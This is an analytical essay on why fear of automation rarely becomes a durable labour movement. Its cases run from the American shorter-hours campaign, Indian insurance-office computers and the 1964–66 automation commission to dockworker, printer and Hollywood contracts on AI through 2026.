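- Only some workers expect a machine to take their job, but nearly all of them would gain from a shorter day at the same pay.
- Workers can win a shorter day in steps, by trade, by city or by the hour, so each success leaves something further to ask for.
- Unions survive between slumps and can keep the demand alive when the fear has died down.
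- A fear of machines that becomes an argument for such a demand will therefore last longer than the same fear by itself.

The weakest of these is the idea that every worker shares the demand. Critics of Roediger and Foner point out that workers often disagreed about how long the week should be. In 1886 some strikers insisted on ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, while others would have taken eight hours' pay. In a later book, Hunnicutt studied a long-running case at the cereal company Kellogg's, which moved to a six-hour day in the Depression and went back to longer shifts during the war. In 1946, 87 per cent of its women and 71 per cent of its men voted to return to six hours. By 1957 only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still had the shorter shift, and the last department gave it up in 1985. Men in particular told Hunnicutt that they wanted the extra money. With the threat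 of unemployment gone, workers also no longer felt that a person who worked long hours was taking someone else's job.

The history better supports the idea of winning in steps, though the campaign did not win most of the steps alone. The average manufacturing week fell from about 69 hours in 1830 to about 50 in 1929. More than 80 per cent of economic historians in one survey agreed that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason, and about two-thirds rejected the view that unions were. In his own study of the years around the First World War, Whaples attributes about half of the fall in hours to rapid growth and only a seventh to rising union membership. This may not have mattered much for the campaign's survival, because each cut in hours made the next target look reasonable, whatever had caused it. The steps also stopped after 1945, when the week settled at around forty hours.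 Union leaders occasionally announced a new push, but most of their members did not want one.

### Was the fear of machines only borrowed?

The carpenters of 1791 objected that their employers paid a flat daily wage in the long days of summer but switched to piece rates in the short days of winter. They were not afraid of machines. The early campaigners said that shorter hours would improve workers' health, give them time to educate themselves and relieve unemployment. In the 1860s the campaign's main theorist, Ira Steward, argued that people with more leisure would want more goods, which would push up wages. By 1912 the favoured argument was that tired workers produced less. The demand for shorter hours lasted while the arguments for it changed, so it did not depend on the fear of machines. The unions of 1932 seem to have added that fear to an existing campaign.

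The fear might still have made the campaign larger or bolder. In 1926 the AFL was asking for a five-day week, and six years later it wanted thirty hours. But by then about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and it is hard to separate the effect of the fear from the effect of unemployment itself. Black's arguments for the bill don't help separate them, because they apply whether the jobs were lost to machines or to the slump. According to the encyclopedia entry *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, he presented the short week as an alternative to public relief and a way of spreading purchasing power. Green put more emphasis on machines, but a witness at a 1935 hearing disputed his figures on output per hour. In testimony published by the Social Security Administration, the witness pointed out that productivity always looks high in a depression because employers have kept only their best workers.

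Fear of automation returned around 1960 without mass unemployment, and the shorter-hours movement did not return with it. Joblessness was therefore probably the stronger force in 1932, while the fear of machines helped explain the lost jobs to people. That was useful to the movement, but it was a smaller role than the counterexample first suggests.

The campaign also turned the fear of machines into a demand that workers share the time machines saved. Green declined even to ask Congress to delay the machines, and an employer who granted the shorter day could install as many as he liked. Strictly speaking, the campaign therefore fails the third test of durability, because it had no demand about the machines themselves to maintain.

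### Office computers in India

Indian unions in the 1960s did campaign against the machines themselves. The state-owned Life Insurance Corporation installed a computer in Bombay in November 1965 and had contracted for a second in Calcutta. Its managers considered their punched-card machines too limited for a business of that size, according to Parliament of India's *Proposed Strike by L.I.C. Employees* (1966). In response, the All-India Insurance Employees' Association campaigned against computers. According to People's Democracy, a Communist party newspaper sympathetic to the union, the campaign kept the computer out of Calcutta and forced the government to appoint a committee, which recommended that employers negotiate with unions before bringing in computers.

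Other unions took up the issue. In national labour talks in 1968, workers' representatives argued that policy should oppose automation except where there was a compelling need, because India had enormous unemployment and little capital (Indian Labour Archives, 1968). This gave workers in any trade a reason to object to an insurer's computer, much as the thirty-hour week had given American workers with secure jobs a reason to care about those without. The government's Standing Labour Committee could not reach a decision, and members of parliament were still asking about job losses at the insurer in March 1969.

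The unions' effect on the pace of computerisation is less clear. By 1970 India had close to a hundred IBM 1401s, the standard business computer of the 1960s, according to Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights*. Import rules also held numbers down, because IBM's licence capped the value of the used computers it could import at 80 per cent of the foreign currency it earned. As late as 1992, a United Nations University study of women in Indian banks predicted that computerisation would intensify "soon". Long union resistance could explain the delay, but so could a shortage of foreign currency. The parliamentary record covers only about three years of the dispute.

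The Indian campaign came closer than the American one to a lasting demand about technology. It had permanent unions behind it and an argument that extended beyond the insurance offices. But the recommendation it won was to negotiate over computers, which implied that some would be introduced.

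## Settlement by government: full employment and the automation commission of 1964 to 1966

In the United States, the fear of automation peaked a few years before the Indian dispute, and the federal government responded before anyone had built a campaign. Congress paid for retraining, cut taxes to raise spending, and set up a national commission. If a movement against machines needs unemployed people, restoring full employment may remove the grievance before the movement can form. The early 1960s are a good test of this explanation because unemployment and public alarm rose and fell together.

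### The alarm and the first response

After a recession that began in April 1960, the unemployment rate reached 7.1 per cent in May 1961, up from 5.0 per cent in May 1959. Conversable Economist recounts a February 1961 *Time* article on the "automation jobless", which warned that the new industries had few openings for the unskilled and semiskilled workers whom machines were replacing. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years.

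The resulting programme was small compared with the number of Americans out of work, about four million. Ben Seligman, research director of the Retail Clerks union, reported in the magazine Commentary in 1964 that of 65,000 unemployed people who had enrolled, 27,500 received training in 1963 and 17,000 were able to use it. He estimated that an earlier law, which offered loans and grants to depressed areas, had created perhaps 20,000 jobs by the end of 1963.

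Seligman thought the government wanted to help displaced workers "not because they are people, but because they are potential Luddites". He criticised the administration, but its allies in Congress gave partly similar reasons. In July 1963 nine senators proposed a commission on automation, in a resolution reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). They called technological change essential to "national prosperity and power", and hoped that helping displaced workers would also reduce friction between labour and management. At least one aim was therefore to head off resistance.

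### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) tried to turn the fear of automation into a larger cause in a memorandum to President Johnson. About 35 people signed it, including the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, the socialist Norman Thomas, and the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington the year before. The three revolutions in its title were nuclear weapons, which had made war useless for settling disputes, the worldwide demand for human rights, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

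Jobs would then no longer be a workable way to distribute income. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right". One of the signatories, the economist Robert Theobald, had argued for such a guarantee in a 1963 essay that filled an entire issue of The Nation.

The memorandum appealed to the unemployed, the civil rights movement and the peace movement together, but it never gained a membership. The committee behind it was a list of names and a post-office box in Santa Barbara, California. It wrote to the president, the leaders of Congress and the Secretary of Labor, and gave ordinary readers no organization to join. Among the signatories, Ralph Helstein led a packinghouse workers' union, Seligman worked for another union, and James Boggs was a car worker. Most of the others were writers, academics and peace campaigners.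 Two weeks later a White House lawyer replied politely that the president had already declared war on poverty and asked Congress for a commission on technology.

The argument was also awkward for the allies it needed. Civil rights marchers had asked for jobs, and unions exist to bargain over them, but the memorandum called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". It did propose public works and housing programmes for a transition period, but Boggs and Theobald dissented even from these because they thought such programmes suited an economy of scarcity.

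The committee also rejected slowing technology to give industry time to adapt, and called for the "planned expansion of cybernation." Near the end of its transition programme, it did suggest that government use its licensing power to regulate the speed of change and limit hardship. A movement about machines might have started from that proposal, but the committee devoted only half a sentence to it.

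Two signatories, Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden, belonged to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which did try to recruit the unemployed. SDS hoped to build an interracial movement of jobless people, mothers on welfare and displaced Southern miners. The United Auto Workers gave $5,000 to help start the work in Chicago, according to an archive's note on *E.R.A.P. and How It Grew* (Rothstein, 1967), which calls the project a practical failure. The Chicago organisers worked from an office beside a large unemployment compensation centre. In September, the SDS Bulletin (1964) reported that an organiser could spend two hours or more with one person, and that the organisers had come to appreciate the "extreme slowness" of the task. Olson's account of why the unemployed rarely organise would lead us to expect such difficulty.

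The queues at the centre were also getting shorter. The projects that lasted longest turned to housing, rubbish collection and welfare payments, and the Vietnam War soon drew the students' attention away. Gitlin later admitted failing "to make a case for the quantitative impact of cybernation". The urban planning scholar Chris Tilly quotes him in *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022), a review in the journal Catalyst.

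### What the commission found

Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. He appointed fourteen members that December, and they met for two days a month from January 1965. The union members were Walter Reuther of the car workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes, a former president of the machinists. Business members included Edwin Land of Polaroid and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. Other members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation.

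Their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed high unemployment since the Korean War on weak demand and not on faster technology. The argument rests on simple arithmetic. When workers produce more per hour, the economy needs fewer of them for the same output. When the labour force grows, more people need jobs. Shorter hours spread the work further. Unemployment therefore falls only if

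*g > p + n − h*,

where *g* is the growth of output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the rate at which hours fall. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, less than half the rate of the previous six years, while the labour force grew faster than before. Unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell, though technology had not slowed down.

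The inequality alone does not show that demand was to blame, since slower productivity growth would also have reduced unemployment, by the same arithmetic as faster output growth. The commission acknowledged this and then asked which factors the country could control and wanted to. Its members thought that deliberately holding productivity down would be "utterly self-defeating", because productivity was the source of higher wages. Their finding that technology was not the cause therefore depended partly on a judgement that nobody should want less of it. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological progress.

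Productivity growth had sped up. Output per hour in the private economy grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 per cent from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, where the gains were largest, the rate rose only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission saw no sharp break and expected none in the following decade. It expected productivity across the whole economy to rise by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while hours fell only slowly. Its optimism therefore depended on output growing by more than 4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment steady, and the United States had seldom managed more than 3.5 per cent for long.

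The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 and doubted that extra demand would always create work for people. He imagined a 1907 commission on the employment of horses. The number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember, so the commission would have forecast further growth and recommended more spending if jobs ran short. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced horses, and no amount of public spending could have saved the horses' jobs. Unlike horses, people can vote, and Leontief expected them to use politics to claim a share of what the machines produced. He thought the automation commission had avoided this question of distribution in order to reach agreement.

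The horse example shows that the commission's remedy works only while employers still need people for the additional output, as they did in the mid-1960s. The unemployment rate was 5.4 per cent when Congress cut taxes in early 1964, 5.1 per cent when it created the commission that August, and about 4 per cent when the commission finished its report. Unemployment fell more among people with eight years of schooling or less than among others, from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent during 1965. Seligman had predicted that the tax cut would do little for the hard-core unemployed, and The Triple Revolution had declared the industrial system "no longer viable", but within two years both claims looked wrong.

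The signatories could have pointed out that part of the later boom came from the war in Vietnam, since they had argued in 1964 that military and space spending was hiding the damage. The commission itself worried about the example of a country with "wartime prosperity and peacetime unemployment".

### What Congress did with the recommendations

The commission did not think growth would be enough for everyone. It asked the government to be an employer of last resort, beginning with about $2 billion for 500,000 full-time public jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It also proposed an income floor for people who could not earn a living. Existing welfare rules generally cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. The commission suggested that Congress study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay families below a set income and reduce the payment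 only gradually as their earnings rose.

This brought the commission closer to the Triple Revolution memorandum than its economic views would suggest. The memorandum called for a guaranteed income on the grounds that jobs were disappearing, whereas the commission wanted one for people who could not or should not work and expected nearly everyone else to have a job.

The commission also proposed fourteen years of free public education, a national computer system for matching workers to vacancies, and federal control of the state-run employment offices. At Johnson's request, the members also considered working hours, the subject of the unions' longest campaign. They reported that they could not agree, and did not publish their differences. They left most of the detailed adjustment to employers and unions, some of whom had already negotiated terms for new machinery, as the Pacific coast dockworkers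 had in 1960.

Congress later took up some of the commission's ideas. It funded public jobs for the unemployed from 1971 and ended the programme about ten years later. President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate, and in 1972 Congress created a federal income floor only for elderly, blind and disabled people. In 1974 it set up a fund to insure private pensions, an idea the commission had wanted studied. The states still run the employment offices, and Congress never made two years of college free nationwide.

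The public had largely stopped worrying about automation by the time any of these laws passed, so the laws cannot explain why the alarm faded. If the government settled the matter, it did so through the tax cut and the growth that followed, and the tax cut preceded the commission.

### The workers whom the average left out

The commission's figures show severe and lasting losses in particular groups, although Conversable Economist's 2014 description of the early 1960s fear as unfounded is fair for the national unemployment rate. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Farming lost even more people, with the number of farmers and farm workers falling from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Output per hour on farms rose by 5.7 per cent a year after the war, while farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent. Those who left with a good education often did well, but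 many others, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

A large number of those migrants were Black. They reached the cities as semiskilled factory jobs were disappearing, and the country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. In 1964 the unemployment rate for non-white workers was 9.8 per cent, about twice the white rate. The commission calculated that if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate by 1975 would be more than five times the national rate, because their jobs were concentrated in occupations that were growing slowly or shrinking. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national rate.

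The commission described the labour market as a queue in which employers hire from the front. How far back they go depends on demand, and each person's place depends on education, prejudice and skill. Black workers therefore gain a lot from full employment and have the most to lose when it ends. The commission recognised this and asked for stronger laws against discrimination. But Reuther, Beirne and Hayes, joined by Young and the public member Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, complained in a signed comment that the report lacked urgency, and wrote that Black Americans "must not be made to wait any longer" for equality.

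Black activists had already been connecting automation with race. Boggs, who worked at Chrysler in Detroit, warned in 1963 that automation would devastate the Black working class, according to an essay on the History News Network. At the March on Washington that August, the union leader A. Philip Randolph asked what good a fair-employment law would do if "profit-geared automation" destroyed the jobs of millions of workers, Black and white (WGBH, *Asa Philip Randolph Speaks from the Lincoln Memorial*). He also demanded full employment and social planning that would "put automation at the service of human needs" (quoted in The Intercept, 2023).

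So the civil rights movement, a durable mass movement, did take up the fear of automation, but as one argument for jobs, much as the AFL had used it in 1932 to argue for shorter hours. The major laws the movement won in 1964 and 1965 covered segregation, discrimination and voting. They gave Black workers a fairer chance at factory jobs but did nothing to stop employers from automating those jobs.

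The historian Jason Resnikoff argues in *Labor's End* that what managers called automation was often a faster pace of work. In the University of Illinois Press's *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he says that the computer was supposed to abolish clerical work but at first required more clerks. If he is right, much of the harm fell on people who kept their jobs, and a campaign about joblessness had little to offer them. Tilly thinks Resnikoff underrates how much labour the machines saved. By Tilly's calculation, output per manufacturing worker more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and faster work can explain only part of that.

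### Did full employment prevent a movement?

Economic growth in the mid-1960s is a good explanation of why the alarm faded. It also weakened the one serious attempt to organise the unemployed, though the Vietnam War and the difficulty of organising them probably mattered too.

Full employment explains less well why no mass movement formed in the first place. Unemployment had been high for most of the years since 1953, and according to the Triple Revolution committee it had not dropped below 5.5 per cent in the 1960s. Organisers had several years to build a movement before the tax cut and did not manage to. Unemployment later rose again, reaching 9 per cent in May 1975, and there was still no mass campaign against automation. High unemployment may be necessary for such a campaign, but these two periods suggest it is not enough.

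In the early 1970s, after years of low unemployment, many factory workers did protest, by striking or sabotaging production. Tilly attributes these protests to speedups and the loss of skilled work. The workers could strike because employers needed them, an option the jobless people at the Chicago compensation centre did not have.

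## Settlement by contract: from the docks in 1960 to Hollywood in 2023 and after

Workers whom employers still need can accept a new machine in exchange for concessions, an option the jobless lack. Pacific coast dockworkers did so in 1960, and the 1966 commission left most of the adjustment to automation to private bargains of this kind. New York's newspaper printers followed in 1974, and Hollywood's writers and actors won contract terms on AI in 2023. These deals suggest that fear of machines rarely grows into a lasting movement partly because the workers best able to lead one tend to get a contract first.

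### Why both sides can gain from a deal

Suppose a machine could do one worker's job and save the employer 100 a year, and the worker's next job would pay 40 a year less. If the employer pays the worker 50 a year to accept the machine, the worker ends up 10 better off than before and the employer still keeps 50. Any payment between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than keeping the old job would. They may argue hard over the amount, but neither gains by keeping the machine out. Once they agree, the worker has no reason to go on protesting and may lose the payment by doing so.

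The example shows only that a deal is possible. An employer who can install the machine without the workers' consent may pay them nothing and keep the whole 100. Workers get a share when they can make it expensive for the employer to refuse, which usually takes a union and a workplace where a few people can stop a great deal of work, such as a pier or a film set. The union must also be able to promise that its members will work with the machine afterwards, or the employer gets nothing in return for the payment. And the employer needs the money, which is easier to find when business is good.

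The deal also leaves out people who have not yet been hired. Suppose the machine also costs 70 a year to someone the employer would have hired next spring. The total loss is now 110, more than the machine saves. The employer and the present worker still both gain from a payment of 50, but nobody in the negotiation represents the person who would have been hired. That person may never know they lost a job, like the young women who never became telephone operators.

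### The Pacific docks

Before 1960, the Pacific dockworkers' contract contained many rules that kept men employed. Eight men worked in each hatch, four resting while four handled cargo. The contract limited sling loads of many goods to 2,100 pounds. Longshoremen had to set cargo down on the pier and move it to another pallet before loading it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) records that employers had been offering since the early 1950s to share the gains of mechanisation if the union gave up such rules.

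The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had resisted labour-saving devices with what *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history on FoundSF, calls guerrilla warfare. Its president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues concluded that this could not go on forever and would end in a showdown that they would face without allies. In 1959 they let employers introduce such devices in return for $1.5 million and a promise to keep the registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from men who left voluntarily. Talks on a permanent deal stalled for a time over exactly what the employers were buying and how much they should pay.

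Employers and the longshoremen's union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. Employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including the $1.5 million already collected. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum weekly income if new methods cut their hours, and paid for early retirement and death and disability benefits. Employers could not lay men off because of automation. In exchange, they could install machinery without union opposition, send cargo straight from truck to ship, and use as few as four men in a hatch when machines did the lifting.

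*The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), posted by ILWU Local 19, the union's Seattle branch, also let employers cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day if a port stopped work in breach of the agreement. Men who disputed an order generally had to carry it out while the grievance procedure ran. The income guarantee did not apply when trade was slack, and only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks could draw on the fund, so men hired later and those without full registration got nothing from it.

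According to FoundSF, the employers saved about $200 million from 1960 to 1966. If that is right, the fund cost them roughly a seventh of what they gained, though the longshoremen also won wage increases. This gap suggests that the union could have asked for much more before the employers had reason to walk away.

For several years the bargain was easy to accept because the container trade was growing. Air Freight News (2023) attributes the rapid growth in container traffic at the Pacific ports in the 1960s to trade from Asia. But containers, which cranes lift straight from ship to truck, removed far more work than the new rules of 1960 had. They eliminated thousands of union jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*.

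On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen walked out, closing the Pacific ports for 134 days in all in what was then the longest dock strike in American history. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* places containers at the centre of the dispute. The grievance had come back, but the union wanted a full week's work or a full week's pay, and the right to pack and unpack containers that members of another union, the Teamsters, were handling. It did not ask to get rid of containers.

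The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to the next grade down, whom the 1960 fund had excluded. Employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay a dollar on every long ton that anyone outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge struck the charge down that May. The strike shows that a contract may not end a grievance for good if the technology outgrows its terms. The 1960 contract also shaped the strike, which was over guarantees and which workers would do the remaining jobs.

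### Lifetime jobs for printers and a ban on automated ports

Similar bargains spread through American industry. A Bureau of Labor Statistics survey (1971) covered railways that cut jobs only as workers left, a guaranteed annual wage on the New York docks, and an automation fund at Armour, a meatpacker that was closing plants.

New York's printers made perhaps the purest trade of automation for job security. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had shut the city's newspapers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. In 1974 it could still stop a paper by refusing to set type, but computers were about to make that threat much weaker. That July, the union signed an eleven-year contract with The New York Times and the Daily News that let the papers automate typesetting and gave about 1,800 printers jobs for life. The Times set its last pages in hot metal in 1978.

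The printers did well out of this, but their trade took no apprentices to replace the members who retired, so the campaign over the technology ended with them. The typographers' national union merged in 1987 into the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which now represents journalists who are bargaining over AI in newsrooms.

East Coast dockworkers have won a contract that comes closer to refusing a machine than anything Bridges signed. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association struck ports from Maine to Texas, demanding higher pay and a ban on automation. They returned to work after three days with the promise of a 62 per cent raise over six years, but negotiators did not settle automation until January 2025. The contract, which runs until 2030, rules out fully automated equipment and lets ports add partly automated cranes if they add workers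 too. The union could hold out for these terms only because its members could close the ports along half the country's coastline, and a three-day strike left little time for anyone else to join.

### Hollywood in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, walked out in July and stayed out for 118 days, until it suspended its strike order on 9 November. Both unions were on strike at the same time for most of the summer.

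AI was one issue among several. Both unions wanted higher minimum pay and better residuals, the payments that writers and actors receive when a studio reuses their work. Streaming had reduced residuals, because a show that is always available on a platform has no reruns to pay for. Writers also complained that studios were hiring fewer of them and for shorter periods. When the WGA proposed rules on AI before the strike, the studios offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that studios have long avoided writing contract terms for technology with no track record, and that this led to the deadlock over AI in 2023.

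The threat was more personal for the actors. SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for a single day's pay and use the digital copies indefinitely. The studios denied this. Negotiators were still arguing over AI in the last week of the strike.

Nobody can say how long either union would have stayed on strike over AI alone, since pay was also at stake. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), most of the writers' minimum rates rose by 5 per cent immediately and by 4 and 3.5 per cent in the next two years, and streaming services agreed to pay a bonus based on viewing figures.

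The writers' AI clauses dealt mainly with credit and disclosure. A studio cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or as source material, so it cannot give a writer an AI draft and pay the lower rate for a rewrite. It must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it. Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reprinted the union's summary, but its headline overstated the terms, since studios could still use AI in other ways.

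The actors' clauses mainly covered digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Studios had to get consent to create and use a replica, and had to pay for it, with exceptions that later became important. They also had to notify the union and bargain before using a "synthetic", an AI-generated figure that looks like a real actor but isn't a copy of any particular person.

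Consent clauses help an actor whose face a studio wants to copy, but not one who is never hired because a synthetic plays the part. Only the duty to bargain over synthetics addressed displacement directly, and it didn't require the studios to make any particular concession.

The Hollywood writers' contract left the use of their work as AI training data unsettled. AI companies build their systems from enormous collections of text and video, and studios own many scripts and films. DLA Piper notes that the writers kept the ability to challenge the use of their existing work to train AI. They did not win a ban on it, a right to refuse it or a share of the money.

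### What the 2026 contracts changed

Both unions returned to the table in 2026 and settled without a strike. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that writers had ratified their contract by 4,282 votes to 456. The actors' talks began on 9 February and ended on 2 May, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) by AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body. That was about two months before the old contract was due to expire. The Directors Guild ratified its deal in June.

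The writers used most of their bargaining power on health insurance, because work had become scarcer and their health fund was running short of money. In its summary of the new terms, the WGA estimates that the fund will receive at least $321 million extra, including $280 million from the companies. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5 per cent in the first year. The contract keeps every AI rule from 2023 and adds one about training.

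The new rule in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* requires a company to notify the union in writing when it licenses writers' work for training a commercial AI system open to the public, and to meet to discuss the licence if the union asks. The talks may cover "remuneration, if any". The duty applies only when an outside company pays for the licence, so it does not cover a studio that trains its own system or licenses scripts to an affiliate, or an AI company that copies scripts without a licence. Writers gained information that may help them in a later lawsuit or negotiation, but they still have no right to refuse a licence.

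Actors won more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes many of the new terms beside the old ones. The main changes in both unions' contracts are these:

| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Same consent and pay rules as for scanned replicas |
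| Altering an actor's performance with a replica | No new consent needed if the change stayed within what was "scripted" | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene counts |
| Replicas that the studio did not make itself | Consent needed, but pay left to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
| Dubbing an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
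| Synthetics | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a fixed schedule, a test of added value, and arbitration |
| Selling work to train AI | Writers could challenge it | Notice of some paid licences, and talks on request, for writers and actors |

The union had also hoped to make synthetic performers expensive. According to TheWrap, people expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that a studio using one pay into a fund what it would have paid a member for the part. The industry called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The payment would have removed the studio's saving on wages, so it would have served more to deter the use of synthetics than to charge for it. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

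The studios agreed instead to a principle strongly favouring human performers, stating that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role a person would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value". The contract does not define that phrase, but a studio must show that the synthetic performer adds something that a replica of a real actor could not. To use a replica, a studio needs the actor's consent and must pay the actor. If talks fail, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages an actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

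That might work while synthetics are a curiosity. It depends on an arbitrator reading a vague phrase the union's way, and on a month's delay costing a studio more than it saves by using synthetics. Both could change quickly if synthetics become cheap and audiences accept them. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that many members fear a sharp fall in work for ordinary actors. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, sees the vagueness as an advantage because the two sides can work out the rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract.

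Another new clause may prove more important than the test. It bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. If studios could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, the union would lose the power that won it a contract. The clause does not cover synthetic performers, which are not replicas of real actors.

In exchange for these terms, the studios got four years of labour peace instead of the usual three. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026), an article in the union's magazine, reports that the studios proposed the longer term for stability and that the union agreed only once they had made it worthwhile. Members approved the deal with 91.42 per cent of the vote. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026), an Associated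 Press report, put turnout at about 19 per cent and described the negotiations as free of drama.

In 2023 about 38 per cent of eligible actors voted, and only 78 per cent of them approved the contract, with AI the critics' main complaint. More than 8,500 writers voted that year, compared with some 4,700 in 2026. Low turnout can mean that members are content, and people vote in greater numbers after months on a picket line. But the figures do not show that members were becoming more mobilised over AI.

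### Did 2023 start a movement?

The demand spread among unions. The actors' 2025 contract for commercials requires 48 hours' notice and written consent before a producer uses a replica (ILN IP Insider, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, 2025). Video-game performers struck for about eleven months from July 2024, with AI the main obstacle to a deal. That strike is better evidence than the 2023 ones that workers will stay out for a long time over AI, because pay was a much smaller part of the dispute. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA members approved new television animation contracts with stronger AI protections by 94.5 per cent to about 5 (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

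Newsrooms and software firms have followed. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, the journalists' union within the CWA, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Politico journalists took management to arbitration over AI reporting tools that made errors and lacked union approval, and management withdrew the tools. Workers at the Microsoft-owned game company ZeniMax won a clause requiring that AI support rather than replace them.

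Such agreements have largely not spread beyond unionised workers. About 130 million American workers have no union representation, according to Axios, and the 16.5 million who have it make up 11.2 per cent of the workforce. Unions represent only 4.4 per cent of people in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, where much of the work is the sort that language models can do. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise where exposure to AI is highest and membership lowest.

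There are some signs that more workers are organising. A software engineer who belongs to a union told Axios of a "large groundswell" of organising among technology workers who no longer think their skills protect them. The number of Americans with union representation reached a 16-year high in 2025. Neither fact establishes how many people joined because of AI, and an active union member is likely to see a groundswell more readily than an outsider.

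Olson's theory helps explain why the clauses did not draw in outsiders. A contract benefits a defined group of workers, which gives them a good reason to pay dues and respect a picket line. An insurance clerk gains nothing from an actor's right to refuse dubbing and cannot claim the same right from an insurer. The clerk would need a law, and unions have had much less success in getting laws passed. Lauren McFerran, who leads the AFL-CIO's technology institute, told Axios that federal progress amounts to "baby steps" and blamed the industry's spending on lobbying. In November 2026 the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* called for laws that would make it easier to bargain, including the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill on union rights. Such laws would extend the method of 2023 to more workers, but they would still have to organise and win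 the clauses themselves.

Unions have begun to take positions on AI issues outside the workplace. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that union leaders criticised a White House plan to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centres, and SAG-AFTRA has backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside groups from outside the labour movement. But most union demands concern the terms on which employers use AI. The CWA's principles call for contracts that set the rules for adoption, so that new tools add to workers' abilities instead of replacing them. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which AI brings safer work and good union jobs.

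The record is mixed on the three tests of durability. Activity since 2023 has lasted only about three and a half years, so it is too early to apply the five-year test. The demand has survived its first concession, because both unions asked for more on the same subject in 2026, much as each gain in the campaign for shorter hours left something further to ask for. The demand passes this test only in a limited sense, though, since neither union asked the studios to give up AI. The effort is failing the test of recruits, because its supporters are mostly union members whose own jobs AI threatens.

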